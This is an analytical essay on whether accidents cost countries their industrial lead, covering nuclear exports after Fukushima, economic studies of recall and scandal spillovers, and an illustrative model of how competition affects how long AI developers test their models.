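China builds reactors mostly at home, while Russia builds them mostly abroad. China has 36 of the 66 reactors under construction worldwide, according to WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear campaign group. In February 2026 Russia was building six units at home and at least 20 abroad, at eight sites in seven countries (CSIS, *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War*, 2026). Rosatom's own totals are 26 units being built abroad and about 40 under contract, according to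 Герцен (2026) in *Росатом законтрактовал около 40 энергоблоков АЭС за рубежом*, an item in a Russian news magazine. Its totals are presumably higher because it counts sites where concrete has not yet been poured.

Construction starts somewhat overstate the position of China and Russia because they leave out reactors built earlier. Most of the world's operating reactors are still in rich countries. Sources also differ on the number of starts. For 2025, the IEA counts ten, nine in China and one in Russia, while the World Nuclear Association (2026) counts eleven, with two in Russia. In both counts, nobody began building a reactor for a foreign customer that year.

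Domestic reactor orders help keep Russia's nuclear exporters in business. Rosatom said in July 2026 that it had 18 new units at various stages in Russia (World Nuclear News, *Rosatom says projects for 18 nuclear units being implemented*, 2026). The national plan calls for 38 by 2042 (Rosatom Newsletter, *Nuclear Growing, But Share Stagnates*). American companies lost that kind of support in the 1970s, and Japanese companies lost it after 2011.

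Neither accident simply handed the lead to rivals of the country where it happened. The United States was the leading exporter at the time of Three Mile Island, but its companies had already lost more than half of their share, largely to West Germany and France. The Soviet Union had just taken first place when Chernobyl happened. It lost that position, and Russia regained it more than a decade later. Fear of reactors probably helped Russia, because it did the most damage where opponents could vote, sue and protest, which weakened the home markets of Russia's competitors. The lead moved towards states that could ignore the opposition, including Russia.

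The buyers changed as well. In 2020 Bangladesh, Belarus, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were building their first nuclear plants, and three of the four had bought from Russia. Sorge and colleagues compared 177 countries and found that those considering a first plant tended to be less democratic than those that were not. Russia, whose government answers to few voters, was therefore selling largely to similar governments.

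The war in Ukraine now threatens Rosatom's position. Finland cancelled a Rosatom plant within months of the 2022 invasion, out of concern for its sovereignty and security. Most existing projects have continued, but CSIS reports that by February 2026 only Uzbekistan had signed a new construction contract with the company since the war began. Turkey, where Rosatom is building four reactors, is considering South Korea for its second site and China for its third. Kazakhstan chose Rosatom for its first new plant and a Chinese company for the next two.

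## Losing the home market that supports exports: Fukushima

Russia's reactor exporters can fall back on orders from their own government. Japanese exporters lost that support after March 11, 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactor cores melted. At the time, Japanese companies were pursuing reactor sales in Vietnam, Turkey and the United States, and they later added Britain. By the end of 2020, all of those projects had failed. Several would have been in trouble even without the accident, though it is the most obvious explanation for their failure.

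### Why a reactor maker needs orders at home

Foreign orders for reactors are rare, so a maker without a home market may go years without work, and its crews get out of practice. China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), which builds constantly at home, takes about six years to build a reactor, compared with a world average of nine, according to China Observers' *The One Unsuccessful Chinese Export*. Steady orders also give suppliers a reason to stay in the business and keep meeting its exacting quality rules.

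A reactor at home can also serve as a reference plant, a working example that a foreign buyer's engineers and regulator can examine. In March 2026, Russia agreed to build a plant in Vietnam with Leningrad II as the model, according to *俄方犯难，日方跑路，越南2035年能用上核电吗？* (唐, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

The Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender, was to finance 70 percent of the plant that Japanese companies planned at Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast. A government that has turned against reactors at home will find such loans harder to defend.

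Hibbs (2017), in *Does the U.S. Nuclear Industry Have a Future?*, points out that a country importing a reactor commits itself to the technology for about a hundred years. Such a country will hesitate to buy from a supplier whose own country may give up nuclear power in ten or twenty years.

### Japan before and after the accident

Before the accident Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied almost 30 percent of its electricity. It planned to raise that share to 41 percent by 2017 and 50 percent by 2030, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. Each of Japan's three reactor makers had a Western partner. Toshiba had outbid General Electric (GE) for the American designer Westinghouse in 2006, and expected its nuclear business to more than quadruple. Hitachi worked with GE, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was designing a mid-sized reactor with Areva, the French state-controlled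 nuclear company. In October 2010 Japan agreed to build two reactors in Vietnam.

These were plans, though, and Japan had no lead in reactor exports to lose. By January 2019 it had still never led a foreign nuclear project to completion, according to The Irish Times' *Japan's nuclear export business shaken to the core*. Its strengths were recent building experience, which most Western makers lacked, and one of the few steelworks able to forge the largest reactor parts.

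By September 1, 2011, only 11 of Japan's 54 reactors were running. The others had closed for maintenance and safety checks, and provincial officials refused to let them restart without assurances that they were safe. Eventually every reactor stopped. A new regulator issued stricter rules in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015.

The government's support for exports wavered only briefly. Prime Minister Naoto Kan, who had played a leading part in the Vietnam deal, tried to stop exports in the summer of 2011, but two of his ministers talked him out of it (Yurman 2011, *Japan's search for nuclear export deals*). His successors promoted nuclear exports.

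The most direct losses came through Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO had been Toshiba's partner in the talks over Sinop, in Turkey, and in a plan for two reactors in South Texas. The two companies withdrew from both, and the American company behind the Texas project stopped work on it, though low gas prices might have ended that project anyway. Mitsubishi Heavy took over the Sinop talks, so Toshiba lost that customer to another Japanese maker.

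The home industry declined more slowly. Employment in Japan's nuclear manufacturing sector fell from 12,678 in 2012 to 10,176 in 2021, and Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Sumitomo Electric left the business, according to KHL's *Why Japan is pivoting back to nuclear power plant construction*. The figures come from a manufacturers' association that wants more state support. The fall of about a fifth is smaller than one might expect with no new plants to build, probably because the safety upgrades gave many people work. But upgrading old reactors doesn't teach people to build new ones. Operators lost skills too. When the Onagawa plant was preparing to restart, more than a third of its technical staff had only ever practised on simulators, according to Energy Connects' *Japan's Nuclear Power Revival Threatened by Lack of Workers*.

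### How the projects ended

Vietnam's parliament cancelled the Japanese plant, Ninh Thuan 2, in November 2016. The Diplomat's *Meltdown Imminent?* reports that Truong Tan Sang, who had been president until that year, later confirmed that Fukushima had raised doubts about Japanese technology and that these contributed to the decision. They can't have been the main reason, because parliament cancelled the Russian plant next door, Ninh Thuan 1, in the same vote. Officials also cited the budget and the economic outlook.

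Vietnam revived its nuclear programme in November 2024 and asked Japan and Russia to come back, so whatever doubts it once had about Japanese reactors no longer ruled them out. This time Japan refused. Its ambassador said the deadline, now 2035, was too close, according to Reuters' *Tight timeline forces Japan to withdraw from major Vietnam nuclear project*. Russia signed an agreement. A manufacturer whose crews were just finishing a reactor at home would have found that date easier to accept. But the Russians themselves expect construction alone to take ten years, and World Nuclear Association's *Vietnam* rates the 2035 target as unrealistic, so the Japanese may have been more candid about the schedule.

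Westinghouse, Toshiba's American subsidiary, failed because of projects in the United States. In 2015 it bought the construction firm that was building four of its reactors, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and so took on the firm's losses. Estimates of the cost overruns range from $13 billion to $18 billion. According to *2017 Top Markets Report Civil Nuclear* (Chesebro and Horne, 2017), a US government guide for exporters, Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and Toshiba reported a loss of $8.4 billion for that financial year, some of it connected with a separate accounting scandal. Toshiba also promised $3.68 billion towards finishing Vogtle, and in 2018 it sold Westinghouse for about $1 billion less than it had invested.

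The overruns seem to have resulted more from the much earlier disappearance of the home market for new reactors in the United States, and had little to do with Fukushima. Nobody started building a reactor there between 1977 and 2013, and one of the main contractors struggled to deliver parts that met the specifications. But the accident may have left Toshiba less able to absorb the loss, since the company had been a contractor or major supplier for 20 of Japan's 54 reactors and most of them were idle.

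Westinghouse's collapse ended Toshiba's plan to build three Westinghouse reactors at Moorside, in north-west England. Toshiba tried to sell the project to KEPCO, South Korea's state-controlled power company, but the talks failed. In November 2018 Toshiba, which was by then leaving reactor building altogether, wound up its British nuclear business.

The Sinop project in Turkey failed because of cost. Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, announced the deal in 2013, two years after the accident, and argued that Japan had a "duty" to share what it had learned. Turkey was evidently willing to buy, but by 2018 the estimated cost had more than doubled. The trading house Itochu, one of the investors, pulled out that April, blaming stricter safety rules, and the Japanese government abandoned the project in December.

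Those rules were partly a response to Fukushima, so the accident contributed to the failure. It is hard to say how much, because big reactors of that generation overran almost everywhere outside Asia. France began building one at Flamanville in 2007 and planned to finish it in 2012. It was already about two years late when the tsunami struck, and it didn't reach the grid until the end of 2024, the first French reactor connected since 1999.

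Wylfa, on the Welsh island of Anglesey, was the last of the export projects to collapse. Fukushima both made the project possible and weakened it. Hitachi bought the site's developer, Horizon, in 2012 from two German power companies, which were selling partly because Germany had just decided to close its own reactors. The British government offered to underwrite two trillion yen, about two-thirds of the cost, but Hitachi still couldn't find investors. It suspended the project in January 2019, wrote off about 300 billion yen and withdrew in September 2020.

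Hitachi's Wylfa project failed over financing, but the lack of an operating reference plant probably didn't help. Hitachi was offering a boiling-water reactor, and none had run in Japan since March 2012. Every Japanese reactor that had restarted by 2019 was a pressurised-water reactor, the other main type. Investors were being asked to fund a design whose existing plants were all idle in Japan.

### Who took the orders

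No rival has built a reactor at any of the sites that the Japanese lost in Vietnam, Texas, England, Wales and Turkey. South Korea is the most likely builder of Ninh Thuan 2, but it still had no contract in early December 2026. Rolls-Royce, a British company, is due to supply small reactors for Wylfa. Russia is building at Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, and has the contract for Ninh Thuan 1, but it won both projects before the tsunami and was the only bidder at Akkuyu.

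So very few orders moved from Japan to its rivals. Japan may also have lost sales less visibly, because a weakened reactor maker doesn't bid. When Saudi Arabia invited offers for its first reactors, China, Russia, France, South Korea and the United States submitted them, but as of April 2018 Japan had offered nothing of note. Without the Fukushima accident, Japan would probably have built a foreign plant or two by now. But Toshiba would still have owned Westinghouse, and Japan would still have had to compete with a Russian company that lends the buyer most of the price.

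### Germany, South Korea and China

Germany reacted to Fukushima more drastically than Japan did. It shut eight reactors within months and its last three on April 15, 2023. The German engineering company Siemens announced in September 2011 that it was leaving the nuclear business, but by then it had little of that business left. It had built reactors in Argentina and Brazil as well as at home, and most of its nuclear work had since passed to Areva. Hibbs attributes the decline to the loss of political support in Germany after Chernobyl. Chernobyl may explain less of it than Hibbs suggests, since work on the last German reactors began in 1982, four years before that accident.

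A shorter interruption did much less harm in South Korea. President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 promising to cancel new reactors and retire old ones on schedule. Korean crews were then building four reactors in the United Arab Emirates and finished them. A later government reversed the phase-out, and the Czech Republic has since chosen a Korean company to build two reactors. The comparison with Japan is loose, because Korea's existing reactors kept running throughout and the foreign order kept suppliers busy while the government opposed nuclear power at home.

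On March 16, 2011, five days after the tsunami, China's government suspended approvals of new reactors and ordered safety inspections of those in operation and under construction. It resumed approvals less than two years later, in October 2012, but only for coastal sites and under stricter safety standards. Meanwhile, builders kept working on most of the reactors they had already begun, so their crews stayed together. China now has 61 working reactors with an average age of 11 years, according to *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an overview from the German nuclear safety organisation GRS.

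China's domestic reactor orders have not been enough to make it the dominant exporter. In the 2010s, CNNC expected countries to import a hundred reactors by 2030 and predicted that China would build nearly a third of them. So far Pakistan is the only foreign country with Chinese-built power reactors. It has six, and a seventh is under construction, with China providing much of the money. Argentina signed a $15 billion contract for two reactors in 2015, and China agreed to lend 85 percent of the cost. Argentina later asked China to lend the full cost, and the deal collapsed after President Javier Milei turned to the United States. Kazakhstan has picked CNNC for two reactors, but it is too early to know whether the company will build them.

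Analysts at China Observers, who follow Chinese policy from central Europe, attribute China's poor export record largely to politics. Many governments don't want to rely on Beijing for decades of fuel, maintenance and training. The Czech Republic excluded Chinese and Russian companies from its reactor tender in 2021. In Central Asia, China has to compete with Russia's Soviet-era ties. A large home market gave China cheap, quick construction and its own design, but foreign buyers had other concerns too.

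### Japan in 2026

Japan has restarted 15 reactors, and another 18 could legally run but don't, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026). The latest restart, in January 2026, was the sixth unit at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which had been shut down for almost 14 years. It was TEPCO's first restart since the accident, and the reactor began commercial operation in April. Another restart, at Tomari in Hokkaido, is due in 2027.

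The remaining reactors may be harder to restart. In January it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. In September its president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, according to Nippon.com's survey *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Space for used fuel is also running out, and the cooling pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full within five years, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026).

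Japan's reactor restarts have been good business for Mitsubishi Heavy, which makes pressurised-water reactors. The company expects record nuclear sales of 400 billion yen in its next financial year, a level it had not expected to reach until around 2030. It also plans to increase its reactor staff by about 10 percent, according to Reuters' *Mitsubishi Heavy to Enjoy Record Year on Japan's Nuclear Reactor Restarts* (2026). This suggests that a company can recover its home-market income without building new reactors.

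New construction is still mostly a plan. In mid-2026 the government set its first numerical target since the accident, of two to five replacement reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 in total by the 2050s. The most advanced candidate is Mihama, on the Sea of Japan coast, where Kansai Electric is surveying the ground for a new Mitsubishi design. Of the three reactors under construction in 2011, two are still unfinished and in safety review, and work on the third is still suspended. About 70 percent of companies in the industry have serious difficulty recruiting specialists, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan sets reactor rebuild target*.

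Abroad, Japanese companies now mostly hope to sell parts for other companies' reactors. In November 2026 Westinghouse ordered components for Poland's first nuclear plant from the engineering firm IHI. The *Joint Fact Sheet for Japan-U.S. Investment*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists IHI, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy as possible suppliers for new Westinghouse reactors worth up to $100 billion. Hitachi has a larger role. According to Bloomberg's *Trump, Takaichi Unveil $40 Billion US Nuclear Project* (2026), the two governments announced in March 2026 that Hitachi and GE Vernova, GE's former energy business, would build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama for up to $40 billion, a project that came out of a Japanese investment fund agreed as part of a trade deal.

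These sums are large compared with the current trade. Japan exported about $1.4 million of reactor parts to the United States in 2024, according to American Action Forum's *U.S.-Japan Trade Deal Investment Commitments in Nuclear Energy*, even though it can make heavy forgings that American industry can't. The president of JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, hopes orders for small reactors overseas will keep domestic suppliers in business. The industry, which in 2010 expected its home market to support its exports, now needs exports to sustain those suppliers until Japanese power companies start ordering again.

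## Measuring how much rivals gain and how much they lose

A rival's gain from an accident depends on how many of the lost sales it picks up and how many of its own customers the accident frightens away. These two effects help explain why Arianespace gained much more than Airbus did. Historical accounts rarely separate them, but they can be separated with a short formula, and economists have measured parts of it for airlines, toys, cars and milk.

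### The arithmetic

Suppose the makers in the country that has the accident, the home makers, sell *H* units a year and their foreign rivals sell *R*. The accident cuts home sales by a fraction *f*, so the home makers lose *fH* units. A fraction *d* of those lost sales goes to the rivals (diversion), and the other customers buy something else or nothing. Contagion costs the rivals a fraction *c* of the sales they had before. Afterwards the rivals sell

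*R*(1 − *c*) + *dfH*

Let *H* = 60, *R* = 40, *f* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6. The home makers lose 30 units, and 18 of those go to the rivals. The table gives the result for different amounts of contagion.

| Contagion (*c*) | Home sales | Rivals' sales | Whole industry | Rivals' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the accident | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| 0 | 30 | 58 | 88 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 46 | 76 | 61% |
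| 0.45 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 34 | 64 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 22 | 52 | 42% |

The rivals sell more than before only if *dfH* is larger than *cR*, which here means that *c* must be below 0.45. Their share can rise even when their sales fall, as long as they fall by a smaller fraction than the home makers' sales, which have halved. At *c* = 0.6 the rivals sell six fewer units than before the accident but still take the lead, with 53 percent of an industry that has shrunk by more than a third. The rival companies have little reason to welcome this, but a government that mainly wants its country to be first might be pleased.

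The result also depends on the size of each side. Suppose the home makers had sold 90 units and the rivals 10, with the same *f* and *d*. The rivals would pick up 27 units, so they would come out ahead even if they lost all 10 of their original sales to contagion. But without contagion, they would have to raise output from 10 units to 37 to serve everyone who wanted to switch, and few small makers have that much spare capacity. Limited capacity lowers *d*, and so does customers' willingness to wait. A simple estimate of *d* for the 737 MAX in 2019, the rise in Airbus's A320 deliveries divided by the fall in Boeing's 737 deliveries, is under 0.04.

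### Airlines after a crash

A company's sales figures show only the net result of diversion and contagion. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, used share prices to separate the two. After a crash, the airline's closest competitors should gain the most from passengers who switch, while fear of flying should hurt every airline. So they measured how much each other airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. They then related this overlap to each airline's abnormal return, the part of its share price change that general market movements don't explain.

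Suppose an airline's estimated abnormal return is −1 percent plus 2 percent times its overlap, the share of its markets that it has in common with the airline that had the crash. An airline with no overlap loses 1 percent, which is the contagion. An airline with complete overlap gains 1 percent, because switching passengers more than make up for that loss. An airline with half its markets in common breaks even.

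In American data from 1978 to 1996, Bosch and colleagues found evidence that close competitors gained from switching while airlines in general lost. An average over all the other airlines would have mixed the two effects and might have been near zero.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, though, and passengers may behave differently. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) cites a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman that found crashes had little or no effect on demand for air travel. Bosch and colleagues also compared airlines within a single country's market, so their results can't show whether passengers switch to foreign carriers.

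### Toys that nobody recalled

In 2007, American regulators announced 82 toy recalls, up from 38 the year before. About half were for lead, and 95 percent involved toys made in China. Freedman and colleagues studied these recalls using sales data as well as share prices. The sales data were monthly estimates for infant and preschool toys in America from January 2005 to December 2007, based on a panel of consumers who recorded what they bought. They concentrated on the Christmas season, when Americans buy about half of their toys.

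Makers with no recalls sold about 25 percent fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than in earlier years. A maker that had recalled one type of toy sold about 30 percent less of that type, relative to its other toys. But sales of those other toys held up better than sales at makers with no recalls.

As a result, some companies with recalls did better than companies without any. Mattel, the largest maker, had 12 recalls in 2007, more than any other company. Its Christmas sales, adjusted for how well its toys had sold earlier in each year, fell 18 percent from the year before, while the whole market fell 25 percent, so by that measure Mattel gained market share. Tomy had no recalls and lost more than the market did. Freedman and colleagues suggest that this was because Tomy sold mostly toy vehicles for preschoolers, a category that had one of the year's best-known recalls, while Mattel sold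 many kinds of toy and could make up some of its losses in other categories.

That recall, by the company RC2, covered wooden trains based on the character Thomas the Tank Engine. Sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5 percent for RC2 and by 42.9 percent for other companies. Other companies' sales of different kinds of toys without the Thomas name fell by 21 percent. After Mattel recalled figures based on Dora the Explorer, a cartoon character, its sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53 percent, but other companies sold over 40 percent more Dora toys of other kinds. Thomas trains look alike, so parents may not have known which ones were dangerous, whereas a child who wanted a Dora toy could have a different kind.

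These comparisons have no control group because the recalls affected the whole American toy market at once. The economy was also weakening at the end of 2007, but Freedman and colleagues point out that book sales held steady that year and video game sales rose by about 43 percent, so Americans had not cut back on everything. If some parents bought video games instead of toys, a comparison of toy makers would miss that part of the diversion.

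### When buyers blame a whole country

Nearly all the recalled toys came from Chinese factories, so parents may have been avoiding Chinese toys in general, not just painted ones. In an October 2007 poll, 45 percent of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. The sales data included too few toys made elsewhere for Freedman and colleagues to measure how many people switched to them.

Economists call the shared standing of a group of makers, such as all those in one country, their *collective reputation*. Buyers can't inspect a dairy or an engine's software, so they judge a maker partly by what others from the same place have done. This helps makers in good times. INSEAD Knowledge points out that national chambers of commerce market their members under a country's brand. But when one maker cheats, buyers punish the others too, including those that did nothing wrong.

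In the formula, compatriots' losses count towards *f* because they are part of what the home country loses. Distrust of a country therefore raises *f* but does not change *c*.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 is one of the best-measured examples. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate that it lowered the value buyers placed on other German carmakers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6 percent.

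They used two methods, difference-in-differences and demand estimation. Difference-in-differences takes the change in one group's sales and subtracts the change in the sales of a group that the event should not have affected. It overstates the loss if the comparison group gains the first group's customers. Suppose BMW's sales fall from 100 to 80 and Toyota's rise from 100 to 110 because some BMW buyers switched to Toyota. The method gives a loss of 30, although BMW lost only 20. Demand estimation models which cars buyers treat as substitutes, so it can account for customers who switch between makers.

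In 2008 it emerged that Chinese milk suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk to make it appear to contain more protein. About 300,000 children developed kidney stones or other kidney problems, and six babies died. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, tracked Chinese dairy exporters through customs records and government inspection results. The export revenue of firms with contaminated products fell by 84 percent relative to the national trend. Revenue at other dairy exporters fell 64 percent as much, or by about 54 percent. Other statistical methods put the loss to this second group at between a half and three quarters.

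About 20 governments banned Chinese dairy products, so foreign shoppers did not always choose to stop buying them. The European Union kept its ban until 2015 and India until 2017. But leaving out the countries with bans barely changes the estimates, so buyers' distrust probably caused most of the damage. The damage stayed within the dairy industry, since exports of other Chinese foods did not fall significantly.

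Firms that inspectors had cleared did no better than firms they had never visited, perhaps because the government's inspectors had missed the melamine and their approval carried little weight. Bai and colleagues found that other exporters lost less in countries where people were better informed about the companies responsible. New exporters lost more than established ones, presumably because foreign buyers had less experience with them.

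Collective reputation also weakens each firm's reason to be careful. Suppose one of ten Chinese dairies that each export $100 million a year sells contaminated milk. At the rates that Bai and colleagues measured, it loses $84 million and the other nine lose about $54 million each, or $486 million between them. The guilty dairy bears about 15 percent of the total loss. If a $200 million test would have prevented the scandal, the ten dairies together would have saved money by paying for it. But the guilty dairy would have lost less by skipping the test, even if it had known the scandal was coming.

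The firm at fault bears some of the cost, even without fines or lawsuits. In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) found that aircraft makers lost an average of $21.3 million in stock market value after a fatal crash that called the aircraft's structure into question. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of the loss. But this estimate leaves out any losses to other firms in the manufacturer's country.

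A country's reputation can also sustain itself. *Export Industry Policy and Reputational Comparative Advantage* (Chisik, 2001) uses a theoretical model to show that two otherwise identical countries can end up with different shares of high-quality producers, with buyers judging both correctly. If buyers expect poor quality from a country, they won't pay more for its goods, so fewer of its makers invest in quality, and the expectation comes true. The reputation then affects which products the country specialises in. A brief scandal might therefore cause a permanent loss by moving a country from a good reputation to a bad, self-sustaining one. The model shows that both outcomes are possible, but not that any real accident has caused such a shift.

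### Twelve years of Chinese milk imports

The melamine scandal also offers some of the longest-running evidence on what rivals gain. The draft paper *Mistrust and Long-term Impacts of Quality Shock* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines China's dairy imports, nearly all of which came from rich countries. From 2008 to 2020, the value of these imports rose by 156 percent relative to other imports, with volume growing much more than prices. Imports rose more in cities closer to the firms with contaminated products, where people also lost more confidence in food safety. Imports kept growing even though, according to Sun and colleagues, no one has found melamine in Chinese dairy products since 2008.

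Their consumption figures allow a rough estimate of *f* and *d*. Dairy consumption in China fell from 8.38 kg per person in 2007 to 7.13 kg in 2013, while imports rose from 0.29 kg to 1.32 kg. Consumption of Chinese dairy products, which is the total minus imports, therefore fell 28 percent, from 8.09 kg to 5.81 kg. The rise in imports replaced about 45 percent of that loss, so foreign dairies gained even as the market shrank. Like the small challenger in the formula, they had sold so little in China before the scandal that contagion could hardly hurt them.

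This estimate is crude. It counts every change between 2007 and 2013 as an effect of the scandal. Some of the imports were also milk powder, which weighs far less than the milk it makes. China's trade agreement with New Zealand, a major dairy exporter, took effect in October 2008, a few weeks after the scandal broke. Sun and colleagues report that their main results hold up when they allow for tariffs and the 2008 financial crisis.

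The gain has lasted long enough to count as a transfer, but only of part of China's home market. China was not a leading dairy exporter before 2008, so it had no world lead to lose. Sun and colleagues also doubt that the same would happen in a rich country, where people trust regulators more. They point to Volkswagen, whose American market share had grown by 5.2 percent by 2017, two years after the scandal. Their explanation is plausible, but two scandals in such different industries are a weak test of it.

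### Which cases get counted

Most of this research follows companies for a short time. Share prices respond to a crash within days, and the toy data end with the first Christmas after the recalls. Bai and colleagues have five years of exports after the scandal, which is long for this field. The claims about the Comet or Fukushima concern whole countries over decades, which is enough time for a maker to design a new product, train engineers or go bankrupt. The formula leaves out these changes because it compares sales just before and just after an accident. A study that stopped after a year would also have missed Arianespace's most lasting gain, which came from the bulk order of rockets that its extra customers made possible.

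Volkswagen recovered quickly but Chinese milk did not, so it would be wrong to multiply the short-run numbers by twenty years or to assume that they fade to nothing.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem, because people remember the accidents that came before a change of leader. Suppose that a third of all industrial leads change hands within twenty years for ordinary reasons. Even if accidents had no effect, about ten of every thirty serious accidents in leading industries would then be followed by a lost lead, which is more than enough for a writer who needs four examples.

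Economists' choice of scandals has a similar bias, because the scandals that make good studies are large and famous. For the toy recalls, Freedman and colleagues counted the newspaper articles that mentioned each company's recall in the following 30 days. Recalls with fewer than ten articles had no detectable effect on sales, and those with more than a hundred had the largest effect. All the recalls in that top group were Mattel's, so the pattern may partly reflect something about Mattel. Still, an estimate based only on famous cases would greatly exaggerate the effect of an ordinary recall.

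A fair sample would select accidents by a rule set in advance, regardless of outcome. The rule might include every accident since 1950 that killed more than a certain number of people in an industry where one country was clearly ahead. One would then record which country led ten and twenty years later. The 60 chemical accidents that Brown and colleagues studied come closer to this than the usual four stories do, although they measured only share prices. The sample would also need leading industries that had no accident, to show how often leads change hands anyway. For example, Douglas overtook Boeing twice in propeller airliners without the help of a disaster.

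Such a list would include accidents that hardly anyone mentions in this debate because the country kept its lead. On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China, and carriages fell from a viaduct. Forty people died. China already had the world's longest high-speed rail network, and the accident resembled those that supposedly cost other countries their lead. The public was furious, and many people accused the railway ministry of putting speed before safety. The government lowered train speeds and temporarily stopped approving new lines, but it soon resumed building, and China now has more high-speed track than the rest of the world combined. In 2015 Indonesia chose China to build its first high-speed line over Japan, whose bullet trains have never had a fatal collision or derailment.

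Samsung would be on the list too. It withdrew its Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 after batteries caught fire, and it was still the world's largest smartphone maker the following year. Neither case shows that accidents are harmless to a leader, because China's railways had a state that would keep ordering trains whatever passengers thought, and Samsung had plenty of other phones to sell. De Havilland had neither advantage, and a list of only companies like it would make accidents look far more decisive than they are.

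## How fear of losing the lead changes how much an AI developer tests

China's railways and Samsung kept their leads after an accident and de Havilland did not, but none of them could have known the outcome beforehand. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, faces the same uncertainty when it decides how long to test a new model. Longer testing gives a rival time to release a better model first, but too little testing raises the chance of an accident that sends customers to that rival. Fear of losing the lead can therefore push a developer to test more or to test less. A warning that countries lose their lead after accidents will make the developer more careful only if it expects to lose more from an accident than from a delay.

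### A small model of testing time

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a developer that tests for *x* months has this chance of leading its industry a few years later:

(*w* − *ax*) × (1 − *λp* × e^(−*bx*))

The first bracket covers delay. With no testing and no accident, the developer's chance of leading is *w*, and each month of testing lowers that chance by *a*. The second bracket covers accidents. An untested model causes an accident with probability *p*. Testing cuts that risk at a rate *b*, quickly at first and then more slowly, because testers find the easiest faults first. An accident removes a share *λ* of the developer's chance of leading, so *λ* = 1 means that it loses the lead for certain.

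Let *w* = 0.6, *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.5, *p* = 0.3 and *λ* = 0.8. With no testing, the developer's chance of leading is 0.6 × (1 − 0.24), or 45.6 percent. A month of testing raises it to 47.0 percent, but a second month brings it back to 45.6. The chance peaks at about 0.9 months, so a developer that cared only about leading would test for about four weeks before release, cutting the accident risk from 30 percent to 19 percent.

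Whether any testing pays depends on the first few days. A very short test costs the developer *a*(1 − *λp*) per month in lost time and gains it *wbλp* per month in avoided accidents. The gain is larger when

*λp* > *a* / (*a* + *wb*)

The left side is the share of its lead that the developer expects to lose by releasing an untested model. With the numbers above, it is 0.24, and the threshold on the right is about 0.14. The table changes one number at a time.

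| Case | Change | *λp* | Threshold | Best testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | none | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.9 months |
| Rivals suffer too | *λ* = 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | none |
| Closer race | *a* = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | none |
| Developer far behind | *w* = 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | none |
| Tests find faults faster | *b* = 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.1 months |

When an accident frightens customers away from every AI company, the developer that caused it loses less ground to its rivals, so *λ* falls and the competitive reason to test disappears. A shared industry reputation has a similar effect, as it did for the Chinese dairies.

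In the closer race, the developer loses twice as much from each month of delay, so it stops testing even though its model is no less dangerous. The decision is close, and the developer would still test if the accident risk were 32 percent instead of 30. A developer far behind loses as much from a month's delay as the leader does, even though it has little lead to protect. Better tests take hardly any longer, but they cut the accident risk that remains after testing from 19 to about 10 percent.

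With these numbers, fear of losing the lead motivates only a little testing. Even if an accident were certain to cost the developer its whole lead, the best testing time would be 1.3 months, and the remaining risk would be about 16 percent. A real developer would have other reasons to test, including lawsuits and concern for the people an accident might hurt. The formula also assumes that the rival does not change its behavior, whereas most published models let rivals respond to each other.

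### Disasters that hurt everyone

Some AI disasters could do so much damage that nobody would care who was ahead. A developer that cares only about its rank would lose nothing in such a disaster, because everyone would be set back equally. Its *λ* is therefore zero, and it has no competitive reason to be careful. A developer that wants the rewards of first place would lose all of them, so its *λ* is 1.

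*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and assumes that a disaster destroys the prize. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

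A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The team then maximises its chance of finishing first times its chance of avoiding a disaster, which is the trade-off in the small model with *λ* = 1.

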